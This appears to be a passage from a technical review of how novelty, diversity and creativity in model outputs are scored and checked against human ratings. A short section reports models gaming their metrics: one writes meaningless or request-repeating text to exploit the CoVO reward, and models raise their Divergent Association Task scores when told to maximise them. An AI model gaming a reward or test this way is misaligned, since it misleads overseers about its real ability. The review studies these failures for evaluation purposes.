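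Among the human medallists, novelty rose with success, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. For the agents, novelty and performance seem unrelated. Bhushan and colleagues measured the agents' novelty relative to their own earlier solutions. From one solution to the next, the correlations between changes in novelty and changes in performance were between −0.03 and 0.06. The agents neither gained nor lost by trying something different, so this is not strictly a trade-off.

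The comparison with medallists also favours the people, because the human sample includes only medal winners, while the agents' average includes their failures, apart from code that never ran. A fairer test would compare the novelty of medal-level agent solutions with that of the medallists' solutions, which would show whether the agents' successful solutions were also unusual.

Some of the waste seems avoidable. Bhushan and colleagues identified 92 solutions that were in both the most novel fifth and the worst-performing fifth. In 87% of these cases, the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median improvement was zero. In a competition on recognising cassava leaf diseases, the agent found an approach unlike any human one and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. A person would probably have given up on it sooner. These runs had a limit of eight hours and ten solutions,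 so agents with more time might do better.

### Training for value and originality together

If outputs lose diversity in training, a different reward might preserve it. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a reward called CoVO (context-based value and originality):

CoVO = log p(request | output) − log p(output | request)

The probabilities come from the original model. The first term measures value and is high if the model could guess the request from the output. The second measures originality and is high if the model was unlikely to write that output. In practice, they average each term over the tokens and adjust the terms so that neither dominates.

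The ghost's soup exercise would score well on both terms, since it is plainly about cooking and loops and few models would include the ghost. The broken omelette exercise would too, because its wrong test suite doesn't make the request harder to guess. CoVO needs a separate check of correctness, which Franceschelli and Musolesi added when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The table gives results on 4,546 problems from the MATH collection.

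| Reward | Correct answers | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.55% | 5.72 | 0.803 |
| Correctness | 33.19% | 5.72 | 0.803 |
| CoVO | 33.29% | 5.82 | 0.803 |
| CoVO and correctness | 33.76% | 5.81 | 0.803 |

With both rewards, accuracy held and word-sequence diversity rose by 1.5%, so the trade-off shrank. But the diversity gain was small, and embedding diversity did not change. The difference in accuracy between the first and last rows is about ten problems, well within chance. The model also gave only one answer per problem, so the diversity scores compare answers to different problems and don't measure whether the model can solve the same problem in more ways.

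NoveltyBench tests a model by having it answer each prompt ten times. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on CoVO as the only reward raised its number of distinct answers from 4.31 to 8.71, while its quality score stayed at 3.9. That score is a total over the distinct answers, since a repeated answer earns nothing, so the same total from twice as many distinct answers means that the typical answer got worse. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model gave 7.13 distinct answers and a quality score of 4.88. A user who reads all ten answers is better off with this version, though its average distinct answer is probably still worse than the original model's.

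Training with CoVO alone had mixed effects on the poems of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The longest passage they shared with any of about 84,000 published poems fell from 149 tokens to 8, and they matched the requested tone slightly better. But the share of poems that followed the line structure of the requested form fell from 36% to 8%. Training with both CoVO and the drift penalty gave a share of 30%.

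### When a score becomes the training target

If a score leaves anything out, a model can raise it without improving. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how a model can exploit CoVO by writing something unpredictable and meaningless, which maximises originality, or by repeating the request, which makes the request very easy to guess from the output. They saw a few such failures when CoVO was the only reward. Keeping both terms and adding the drift penalty prevented most of them.

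A model may not need training to raise its score on a test. Nakajima and colleagues named the Divergent Association Task in their prompt and told models to maximise their score on it. Most model families then scored higher than they did with the ordinary instructions, probably because their training data described the test. Scores based on a judge can also be misleading. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to use more approaches according to one judge, a second judge found that it used fewer.

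Effective diversity is harder to exploit than plain diversity, but its validity check has to be strict. Shypula and colleagues use a lenient check, so a model trained to maximize their count could get a perfect score by writing 32 one-line functions that ignore their input and each return a different number from 1 to 32. The equivalent for exercises would be fifty correct problems that each ask students to print a different number. A teacher would notice this at once, so people should read a sample of the outputs whenever a score has been used as a reward.

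## Collecting human ratings to check the scores

Reading a sample of outputs can reveal that a score is badly wrong. To find out how well a score works in general, we have to compare it with many human judgements, which also contain errors. Averaging over more raters reduces the error from random differences between individuals. Groups of raters can also differ systematically, and adding more raters of the same kind doesn't reduce that error.

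### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile began to develop in the late 1970s. It treats a product as creative if suitable judges, working separately, agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, give these rules:

- The judges know the domain, all about equally well.
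- They work alone, and the researcher gives them no training and no criteria.
- They rate the products relative to each other, not against the best work in the field.
- Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
- If the task is new, the judges also rate technical quality, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" just means "well made".

If the judges' ratings are reliable enough (usually 0.70 or higher, on a measure explained below), the researcher averages them.

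Because the ratings are relative, a 4 in one study is not comparable to a 4 in another. Anyone comparing generators should therefore have all the outputs rated in one pool.

The rule against giving judges criteria makes sense for measuring overall creativity, but it is less suitable for checking a novelty score, because judges may rate something other than novelty. *A CAT with caveats* had sixteen graphic designers rate 60 artworks, and those told to discount technical execution agreed with each other more than those who were not. When raters score separate properties, it seems better to define each one for them and keep the other rules.

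### Measuring agreement

Suppose two teachers rate the novelty of three exercises from 1 to 5. They give the first exercise 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement within exercises with the disagreement we would expect if the ratings were shuffled:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

For ratings on a numerical scale, the disagreement between two ratings is their squared difference. Within the three exercises, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Over all 15 pairs of the six ratings, the average is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. Alpha also works for categories, for any number of raters, and when some ratings are missing.

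The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the exercises. It has several versions. The simplest, for k raters per exercise, are

ICC for one rater = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

ICC for the average of k raters = (B − W) / B

W is the variance of the ratings within an exercise, averaged over the exercises, and B is k times the variance of the exercises' average ratings. Here W is 0.33 and B is 4.5, so the ICC is 0.86 for one teacher and 0.93 for the average of both. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that the first ICC is the expected correlation between two single raters, and the second is the expected correlation between the averages of two independent groups of k raters.

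The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of n raters has

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect score can't fully match noisy ratings. The average rating of an exercise consists of the value that an unlimited number of similar raters would give it, plus noise. A reliability of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in the averages is real. A score that equalled the real values exactly would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the averages. If the score is noisy too, the limit is lower:

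highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the highest correlation we can expect is √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. This formula is for Pearson correlations and holds only roughly for rank correlations. An embedding distance between two fixed texts is the same every time, so its reliability is 1. An LLM judge may change its answer, so we need to run it several times and correlate the runs to estimate its reliability.

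When outputs have different numbers of raters, Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling directly:

ceiling = √((V − noise) / V)

V is the variance of the outputs' average ratings. The noise is the variance of each output's ratings divided by the number of ratings it received, averaged over all outputs. Cumlin recommends at least 50 outputs with three ratings each. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate groups of raters. On a collection of speech recordings, both were 0.80.

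The ceiling can be much higher than the correlation a single person achieves. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings from 80 raters, whose average is so reliable that the ceiling is 0.99. One trained rater's scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with that average. An automated score that reached 0.70 would beat a typical rater but still be far below the ceiling. A comparison with "human level" should state whether it means a single rater or the ceiling.

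### Experts or lay readers

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had ten published poets and 106 college students rate 205 short poems by other students. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, repeated the design with 203 short stories and ten writers. The 106 students rating stories were together as reliable as the ten writers (0.93 and 0.92). The Spearman-Brown formula gives the figures for smaller groups:

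| Raters per story | Reliability, students | Ceiling, students | Reliability, writers | Ceiling, writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With three students per story, even a perfect score could not get beyond a correlation of about 0.5.

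Averaging over more students would not have reproduced the writers' ratings, though. The average ratings of the two groups had a correlation of 0.71 for stories and only 0.22 for poems, when noise in the ratings would have limited it to about 0.92 and 0.88. The students agreed with each other, but on something other than what the poets meant by creativity. Kaufman and his co-authors suggest that the gap is smaller for stories because most people read more fiction than poetry.

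Experts don't always agree with each other. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges of haiku agreed so poorly (an ICC below 0.20) that the researchers left the ratings out of their analysis. Training may also narrow the gap between experts and others. Stephen Dollinger and Michelle Shafran showed five people without art training 16 drawings along with experts' ratings of them. Their ratings of 20 other drawings had a correlation of about 0.9 with artists' ratings. The study had no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this agreement came from the training.

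The right raters for programming exercises depend on what is being rated. A lay reader can see that the ghost in exercise C is unusual, but it takes a teacher to recognise the task as repeated halving, which is in many textbooks. Beginners are the right raters for whether an exercise is understandable or fun.

### Sixty models and sixty people

The choice of raters can reverse the result. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models for stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the obvious plot. Two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience served as the experts and rated all 431 stories that remained after filtering by length. Five lay readers rated each story in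 a subset of 273, and three LLMs rated them all. These are the average creativity ratings out of 5:

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The automated scores broadly agreed with the experts. Human-written stories scored higher on novelty, surprise and diversity, while the models' stories were longer and had more complex sentences. Lay readers and LLM judges gave higher ratings to stories with a more varied vocabulary and lower ratings to stories far from the others in meaning.

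The agreement between experts and automated scores is weaker evidence than it looks. The best predictor of expert ratings was a story's average embedding distance from the other stories for the same three words. Ismayilzada and colleagues call this diversity, but it works like a novelty score that uses the other stories as its reference corpus. The score they call novelty, which is based on how unrelated the words within a story are, did not predict expert ratings. They also analysed people's and models' stories together without controlling for who wrote each one. Experts preferred the people's stories, so almost any measure that distinguishes people's stories from models' would have predicted the ratings. The agreement therefore doesn't show that embedding distance can rank two models' stories correctly.

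Their study also shows why a paper should specify which ICC it reports. The lay readers' ICCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, but the paper doesn't specify whether they apply to one reader or to the average of five. If 0.43 is for one reader, the average of five has a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89. If 0.43 is for the average, the ceiling is 0.66.

**Blind presentation.** Raters should not know which generator wrote an output, because information about who made something can change its ratings. In an experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, students rated collages as more creative when they had been told the artists' ages, whether or not the ages were true. Hiding the label may not be enough, however. Ismayilzada and colleagues did not tell the experts who had written the stories, but the experts guessed correctly whether it was a person or an AI 94% of the time, and may have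 marked down stories they recognised as AI writing. Lay readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories, so recognition doesn't always lower ratings. Asking raters to guess the source after they have finished rating shows how well the blinding worked.

### One rating or several

"Creative" can mean something different from "good to read". In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a 2026 study from Kyoto University, Sathya, Huang and Cheng had Gemini 3.0 Pro write twelve stories in four tones, from surreal to clinical. Each of 115 people read one story, rated its creativity and how much they enjoyed it, answered eleven narrower questions, and then rated its creativity again.

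Sathya and colleagues conclude that perceived creativity follows novelty, while enjoyment follows emotional resonance. The claim about enjoyment is well supported, with weights of 0.51 for resonance and −0.03 for novelty in their model. But resonance also had a larger weight than novelty in their model of creativity (0.42 against 0.31), so resonance mattered for both ratings and novelty only for creativity. The weights for single questions are less trustworthy because the main text and the appendix report different values. For example, the weight of fresh vocabulary for creativity is 0.44 in one and 0.18 in the other.

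Ratings of creativity and enjoyment correlated at 0.76. Part of this may reflect how generous each rater was, since the same person gave both ratings at the same time. Even so, 16 people found their story creative but not enjoyable, and only four found it enjoyable but not creative. Answering the narrower questions led 59 of the 115 people to change their creativity rating, so it is better to ask for an overall rating first.

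Raters may score different properties similarly even when asked about each one separately. In the study with 60 models, the experts' ratings of creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness had correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with each other. Ratings like these can't show whether a novelty score measures novelty or general quality. One remedy is to include outputs that are high on one property and low on another, such as exercise D, which is very unusual but broken. If raters give D a low novelty rating, they are probably rating its quality.

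### Rating the diversity of a set

People also mix up variety and quality when they rate a whole set. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, noticed in pilot experiments that people gave varied but poor sets low diversity ratings. They therefore had raters judge the quality of one text first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also had to write their own text, to make sure they had read the prompt. Sets of more than ten texts proved too hard to judge.

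Human ratings and automated scores can differ a lot. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, the best method's diversity was 31% higher in human ratings, but 10.5% higher in automated scores, than that of a method with very poor stories (1.8 out of 5 for quality).

To test whether people can judge diversity of content, Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible, then reword one of those responses five times. Other workers rated the diversity of both kinds of set. With the best cut-off, these ratings classified 81% to 95% of the sets correctly, depending on the task. The right answers are known in advance, so the test is a good way to check raters before the real rating begins. When workers were asked to rate only the diversity of wording, which was meant to be equal, they still gave higher ratings to the sets with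 varied content.

There are three common ways to collect diversity judgements:

Tevet and Berant got better results from asking raters to score the diversity of a whole set than from averaging similarity ratings for every pair. Rating whole sets also cost a third as much. Their results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

**Choosing between two sets** avoids the problem that some raters are more generous than others, but it doesn't show how large the difference between the sets is or whether both are poor. Tevet and Berant found no clear advantage over ratings.

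**Sorting outputs into clusters**, as the experts did with CreativeDC's exercises, gives a count that is easy to interpret. When two people sort the same set, we can compare their decisions on each pair of outputs. Suppose one teacher puts only A1, A2 and A3 together, while another also puts B and C together. They disagree on one of the 15 pairs, for a kappa of 0.81, but the first counts four clusters and the second three. Agreement on pairs can therefore be high even when the counts differ considerably.

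### A procedure for a validation sample

1. Write one question for each property, with a definition, and choose raters who can answer it. For novelty relative to textbooks, that means teachers.
2. Draw at least 50 outputs, and preferably 200, in equal numbers from each generator. Cover the whole range of the automated score, and include outputs that are novel but broken or useful but ordinary.
3. Remove anything that reveals the source, mix the outputs, and give each rater a different random order.
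4. Run a pilot with three raters and estimate the reliability r of a single rater. To reach a reliability of R, you need n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)) raters per output. If r is 0.3 and R is 0.8, that is ten raters.
5. Collect the ratings without letting raters confer. Ask them to guess the source at the end.
6. Report the reliability, the ceiling and the correlation between the score and the average ratings, with its margin of error. With 50 outputs, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. With 200, the interval is 0.39 to 0.60.
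7. Compute the correlation again within each generator's outputs. If it disappears there, the score may only be picking up a difference between the generators that raters also notice, such as the length of their outputs.

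## Testing embedding and word-overlap scores against people

Researchers have tested word-overlap and embedding scores by correlating them with readers' ratings, by editing texts in a known way to see which scores change, and by comparing the scores with each other.

### Correlations with readers' ratings

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 200 short stories. People posted 100 of them on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 100, 20 each, for different prompts from the same forum. Without knowing who wrote each story, 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail).

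The researchers then computed seven scores for every story:

- The Creativity Index measures how much of the wording does not occur on the web.
- *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a language model finds the text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.
- The expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) measures how varied the vocabulary is.
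- Sentence diversity is the mean embedding distance between the sentences of one story.
- Three scores measure repeated sentence structure. They use *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb. One of the three is the compression ratio, which shows how much a file of the story's parts of speech shrinks when a program compresses it.

Most of the rank correlations between scores and ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with creativity and at most 0.11 with any other quality. Perplexity was weakly negative almost throughout, with −0.23 for effectiveness as its strongest result. Sentence diversity was also slightly negative. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between the compression ratio and elaboration, so stories with more repetitive sentence structure seemed slightly more detailed.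 (An LLM judge in the same study did little better.)

Tutone and colleagues suggest explanations that their study did not test. Readers may find unpredictable text disjointed. A story whose sentences are far apart in meaning may lack a connecting thread, and too much variation in vocabulary may look like inconsistency. Descriptive writing often uses parallel sentences, which might explain the 0.29.

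Story length could explain some of these results more simply. Long stories tend to seem more elaborate. Their parts of speech also compress better, and their EAD is usually lower because EAD corrects only partly for length. Length would therefore make ratings correlate positively with the compression ratio and negatively with EAD, as they did among the human stories. Both correlations were negligible among the models' stories, which the prompt limited to 200 to 500 words. This explanation is also a conjecture, but counting the words in each story would be enough to test it.

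The ratings are also noisy. The average story got only 2.2 of them, and the study does not report how well the raters agreed. The students who rated stories for Kaufman and his co-authors each had a reliability of only 0.10. If these raters were similar, their averages would have a reliability of about 0.20, and even a score that matched the noise-free ratings exactly would correlate with the averages at only about 0.44. With 200 stories, the 95% confidence interval around 0.07 is −0.07 to 0.21, so the index's correlation with noise-free ratings could be as high as about 0.47 (0.21/0.44). The study shows that the Creativity Index cannot predict what two readers will think of a story, but it is weaker evidence that the index is unrelated to what a large panel would think.

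Translation adds more noise for the word-based scores. The raters could read every story in English or Italian, and 91% were native speakers of Italian. Raters who read a translation saw different word sequences from the ones the scores presumably measured.

Sentence diversity measures variation within one story, so this result is not evidence about the diversity of a set of stories. A generator can write fifty very different stories that are each tightly focused.

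### Expert readers and unseen word sequences

Several of these scores assume that unusual wording is a sign of creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 26 professional writers, who read 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and 50 passages on the same subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. A smaller follow-up used ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

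The researchers split each passage into short expressions at the punctuation marks and selected about half of them. The writers decided whether each expression made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if all three answers were yes. The researchers collected 8,618 such judgements.

Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty using the models' own training texts, which are public and contain trillions of tokens. For each word, they took the longest preceding sequence that occurs in those texts and calculated how often the word follows it. They combined these probabilities into a perplexity for the expression.

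Writers were more likely to judge unusual wording creative, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.96 for each standard deviation of (log) perplexity. If 5% of expressions with average perplexity are creative, about 9% of those one standard deviation above average are. But about 91% of the judgements of expressions in the most novel quarter were "not creative". For example, one of GPT-5's characters says his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is very rare wording but did not make sense in context. The score also missed creative expressions made of common word sequences, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity.

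The 91% sounds worse than it is, for two reasons. First, the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so 9% is above average. Second, the writers disagreed about which expressions were creative. Among the most novel expressions, 79% did not get a single "creative" judgement from the roughly three writers who saw each one. This figure would be 91% if the writers had always agreed, and about 76% if each had picked 9% at random, so no score could have predicted their judgements well. The reported kappa of 0.78 for novelty overstates their agreement because it sets chance agreement at 50%. Two raters who answered "no" at random 93% of the time would agree on 87% of expressions.

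A more serious problem for anyone comparing generators is that the meaning of n-gram novelty depended on who wrote the text. Unusual wording fitted its context as often as ordinary wording in the New Yorker passages, but less often in the models' passages. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered the odds of fitting the context by 16% for OLMo and by 38% for OLMo-2. A model can therefore raise its n-gram novelty by writing phrases that don't fit their context.

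Researchers disagree about whether n-gram novelty is usable at all. Padmakumar and colleagues keep it but take its harmonic mean with a quality rating. Larger models and models with more post-training score higher on this measure, and prompts that ask for novelty slightly raise originality and slightly lower quality. The harmonic mean gives low scores to novel phrases that don't fit, provided that the quality rating catches them. It still undervalues creative expressions in ordinary words, because their n-gram novelty is low.

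Saakyan and colleagues judged single expressions, while people who use n-gram scores average them over whole texts or thousands of texts, which removes much of the noise. So neither side has quite tested what the other claims. Averaged scores can agree with experts. The odds that an expression was judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and OLMo as for New Yorker writers, and the Creativity Index also ranks professional writers above models. But professional writers and models differ in many ways, and almost any of those differences could produce the same ranking.

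### Editing one feature at a time

Editing experiments avoid noisy ratings because the experimenter knows what has changed. *GENIE* scores a story's novelty separately for features such as plot and setting, and its validation includes such an experiment. For each of six features in 100 stories by language models, GPT-5.4-mini proposed three alternatives, such as a travelling river-barge market instead of a grocery store. GPT-4.1-mini then rewrote the story once for each alternative, changing only that feature. Excluding rewrites that had turned into logs, reports or poems left 1,594 pairs of an original story and its rewrite. Another 300 pairs consisted of a story and a rewording that kept its content.

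A novelty score should change when the content changes, but not when only the wording does. The effect sizes in the table are the average change in the score divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Change to the story | *GENIE* (score for that feature) | Cosine distance | Creativity Index | NoveltyBench model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
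| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Rewording only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

All the scores compare a story with the same population of other model-written stories, which the Creativity Index used instead of the web. The Creativity Index responded more strongly to a rewording (1.29) than to a new plot (0.93). The NoveltyBench model, which a separate research group trained to decide whether two answers are distinct, responded more strongly to a rewording than to any change of content. The group trained it on short answers, which may be why it struggles with whole stories.

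Cosine distance responds much more to a new plot than to a rewording, although its effect sizes, 0.22 for a new plot and 0.45 for a rewording, make it seem to have the same flaw. The effect size is the average change in distance divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so for the same average it is larger when the changes are more consistent. The average change is about 0.01 for both kinds of edit, but the standard deviation is about 0.05 for a new plot and 0.01 for a rewording. Suppose a new plot moves half of the stories by +0.06 and the other half by −0.04. The average is 0.01 and the effect size is 0.2. If a rewording moves half of them by +0.015 and half by −0.005, the average is only 0.005, but the effect size is 0.5. New plots don't change the distance in a consistent direction, which is reasonable when the new plot may be more common than the old one.

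This also explains how cosine distance passes the experiment's test of robustness to rewording. An ordinary significance test can't show that rewording has no effect, so the experiment uses an *equivalence test*, which starts by assuming that rewording shifts the average score by at least a stated margin. It consists of two tests, one to rule out a rise of that size and one to rule out a fall. The margin here is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the original stories' scores. If that standard deviation were 0.05, the margin would be 0.01, and an average shift of 0.005 would fall inside it. *GENIE* also passes, while the Creativity Index and the NoveltyBench model fail.

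Passing the test means that rewording a story changes its score little compared with the differences between stories. It doesn't show that the score is sensitive to content, because a new plot changes the score about as little on average, and that change might also pass if tested the same way.

*GENIE* has an advantage over the other scores in this experiment because the edits are based on its own features. The edits change the plot, and *GENIE* compares answers to questions about the plot, so its sensitivity to them is almost built in. The rewording test is fairer, although a method that compares short answers will naturally be unaffected by most differences in wording.

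The edits also changed more than planned. Three members of the research team checked 270 pairs and found that 93% of the plot edits had worked, but only 22% had left the other features alone, compared with 87% of the setting edits. Some of the stories became strained, such as one told by a store's canned goods in chorus. No outside reader judged whether an edited story was more novel than the original, but people did check parts of the method. Two members of the research team reviewed 50 generated questions and 50 assignments of questions to features. Hired annotators checked the model that rates how similar two answers are. On 3,000 pairs of answers, the annotators' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.59, and their agreement with the model was 0.66. For answers about plot, the figures were lower, at 0.44 and 0.55.

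### Film plots, household problems and research papers

A score that works for stories may fail in other domains. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled a creative and an uncreative group of texts in each of three domains and checked which scores distinguished the two groups. A higher Creativity Index, higher perplexity and fewer common templates are supposed to indicate creativity. Each table cell gives the creative group's score first.

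| Domain | Groups | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 150 by people, 150 by models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 77% / 97% |
| Solving problems with everyday objects | Unconventional and conventional solutions | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 39% / 32% |
| Machine-learning papers | 513 accepted, 513 rejected | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 55% / 63% |

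Perplexity fails in all three domains because its differences are tiny compared with the variation within each group, and two of the three are in the wrong direction. The templates give differences in the right direction for film plots and papers but in the wrong direction for problem-solving.

The Creativity Index clearly separates the groups only for film plots, where they are about three standard deviations apart. But "creative" in that domain means that a person wrote the plot, so any detector of AI writing would have done as well. Lu, Liu and colleagues also left out well-known films so that their plots would not be in the reference corpus, which probably raised the human scores. In the other two domains, where the groups are meant to differ in their ideas, the index barely separates them.

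The labels are imperfect too, because a conference accepts or rejects a paper for many reasons besides novelty, even though the researchers matched the two groups on their ratings for soundness and presentation. When six graduate students picked the more creative text in 30 pairs per domain, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Even a score that matched the students' choices perfectly would seem wrong about a quarter of the time. But imperfect labels can't explain a score that shows no difference at all between the groups.

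The Creativity Index also depends on the lengths of the word sequences it counts. Measured against a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text, the gap between human and model film plots is 0.22 when only five-word sequences count, 0.19 for lengths 5 to 7, and 0.09 for lengths 5 to 11. Few texts of either kind share eleven words in a row with a corpus, so each extra length adds values near 1 to both averages. The choice of corpus matters too. The human plots' score for five-word sequences is 0.48 against the Dolma sample and 0.65 against a different corpus. Human plots score higher than model plots in every version, but the size of their lead depends mostly on the settings.

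The researchers also tried a score for ideas instead of words. A language model extracts the five most distinct concepts from a text, and the score is the mean embedding distance between them. On 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts per domain, the creative and uncreative averages were 0.447 and 0.421 for film plots, 0.402 and 0.402 for problem-solving, and 0.420 and 0.435 for papers. Like sentence diversity in the study by Tutone and colleagues, this score measures distances within one text, and a text can combine distant concepts and still closely resemble existing ones. Its failure to separate the two groups consistently doesn't show whether embedding-based novelty scores work, because those measure the distance to other texts. For machine-learning code, that distance agreed moderately with people's ratings of novelty.

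### How well the scores agree with each other

When two scores disagree about the same outputs, they can't both match readers' judgments. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a judge's ratings, embedding distances and word overlap agreed only moderately on which of five generation methods were more diverse. The three seem to agree better on novelty, except when comparing single outputs.

| Novelty scores compared | Ranking the five methods (Kendall's tau) | All 58,090 outputs (Spearman's rho) | Outputs in the same set (Spearman's rho) |
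|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and word overlap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Embeddings and word overlap | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The scores largely agree on which prompts lead to novel outputs, but much less on which of ten outputs for the same prompt is the most novel. A teacher picking one exercise from a batch faces the second choice.

The agreement on methods is also partly automatic. Novelty here is the difference from the model's ordinary responses, so ordinary sampling should come last under any of the scores. With five methods, this means that every score should order four of the ten pairs the same way. If we assume that ordinary sampling always comes last and drop it, the tau for the other four methods is (0.83 × 10 − 4)/6, or 0.72, for the judge and embeddings, 0.42 for the judge and word overlap, and 0.25 for embeddings and word overlap. Different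 scores are therefore likely to rank serious competitors differently.

One reason is that word-overlap novelty is already near its maximum for outputs that the judge rates 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty, so it can hardly distinguish them from outputs rated 5. Embedding distance keeps rising across all five levels.

Changing the embedding model matters little for novelty. Across the 60 combinations of generator, task and method, average scores from three models had correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 with the judge's. For diversity, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.67, so the choice of embedding model can affect how well a diversity score seems to work.

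No people rated these outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that agreement between LLM judges shows that they are consistent, not that they are correct. The same applies to agreement between a judge and a distance measure. All three scores could reward the same strange but useless outputs.

### What the scores are still good for

The evidence for these scores is much better for finding similar texts than for rating creativity. D K and Hatzel asked people which of two stories was closer in plot to a third, and tested whether embeddings made the same choices. They had GPT-5 reduce each story to its abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and embedded those instead of the full text. The embeddings' choices matched the annotators' 82% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 86% of the time. With only 100 comparisons, the two rates are practically tied.

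Embeddings did worst where the differences were subtle. When the third story was by a person and the two candidates were by different models, embeddings matched people's judgments 50% of the time, the same as guessing. There were only 11 such cases, and the annotators agreed on 73% of them.

For exercises, the equivalent is to reduce each one to the task the student's program must perform, then use the embeddings to decide what to read. A teacher can sort the 1,225 pairs in a set of fifty exercises by distance and read the closest 60, which would probably include any doubling exercises like A1, A2 and A3. Searching a textbook collection the same way gives the few published exercises that a person should compare with each new one.

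The search can miss copies that hide the same task behind a different story, so it also helps to read a random sample of the remaining pairs. If a sample of 100 contains no repeats, the true share among the remaining pairs is probably below 3%. That could still mean 35 repeats out of 1,165 pairs, so a sample this small shows only that the search isn't failing badly.

Word overlap is better for finding verbatim copies such as exercise B, because anyone can check a long shared sequence by comparing the two texts.

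Syntactic templates can reveal stock phrasing. In model-written film plots, Lu, Liu and colleagues kept finding variations of a sentence saying that someone's life "takes a turn when" they meet someone or something happens to them. Human-written plots used more varied constructions. A developer could use templates to find the phrases that a generator overuses and change the prompt, without treating the template rate as a measure of creativity.

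The scores can also help screen many generation methods before anyone reads the outputs, if the differences between methods are large and each method has outputs for many prompts. If a method barely changes the embedding distance from the model's usual outputs, it probably isn't worth an expert's time. Readers have to choose among the remaining methods, and they should see several outputs per prompt instead of only the highest-scoring one.

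## Testing LLM judges against people

Embedding distances and shared word sequences show which texts are similar, but not whether the similarity matters. We can ask an LLM judge that question in plain words, such as whether a student who has solved A1 has anything left to work out in A2. We can also ask it to rate how creative an exercise is from 1 to 5. Studies comparing judges' answers with people's have found everything from no relationship to closer agreement than the people had with each other.

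### Perfect marks for every story

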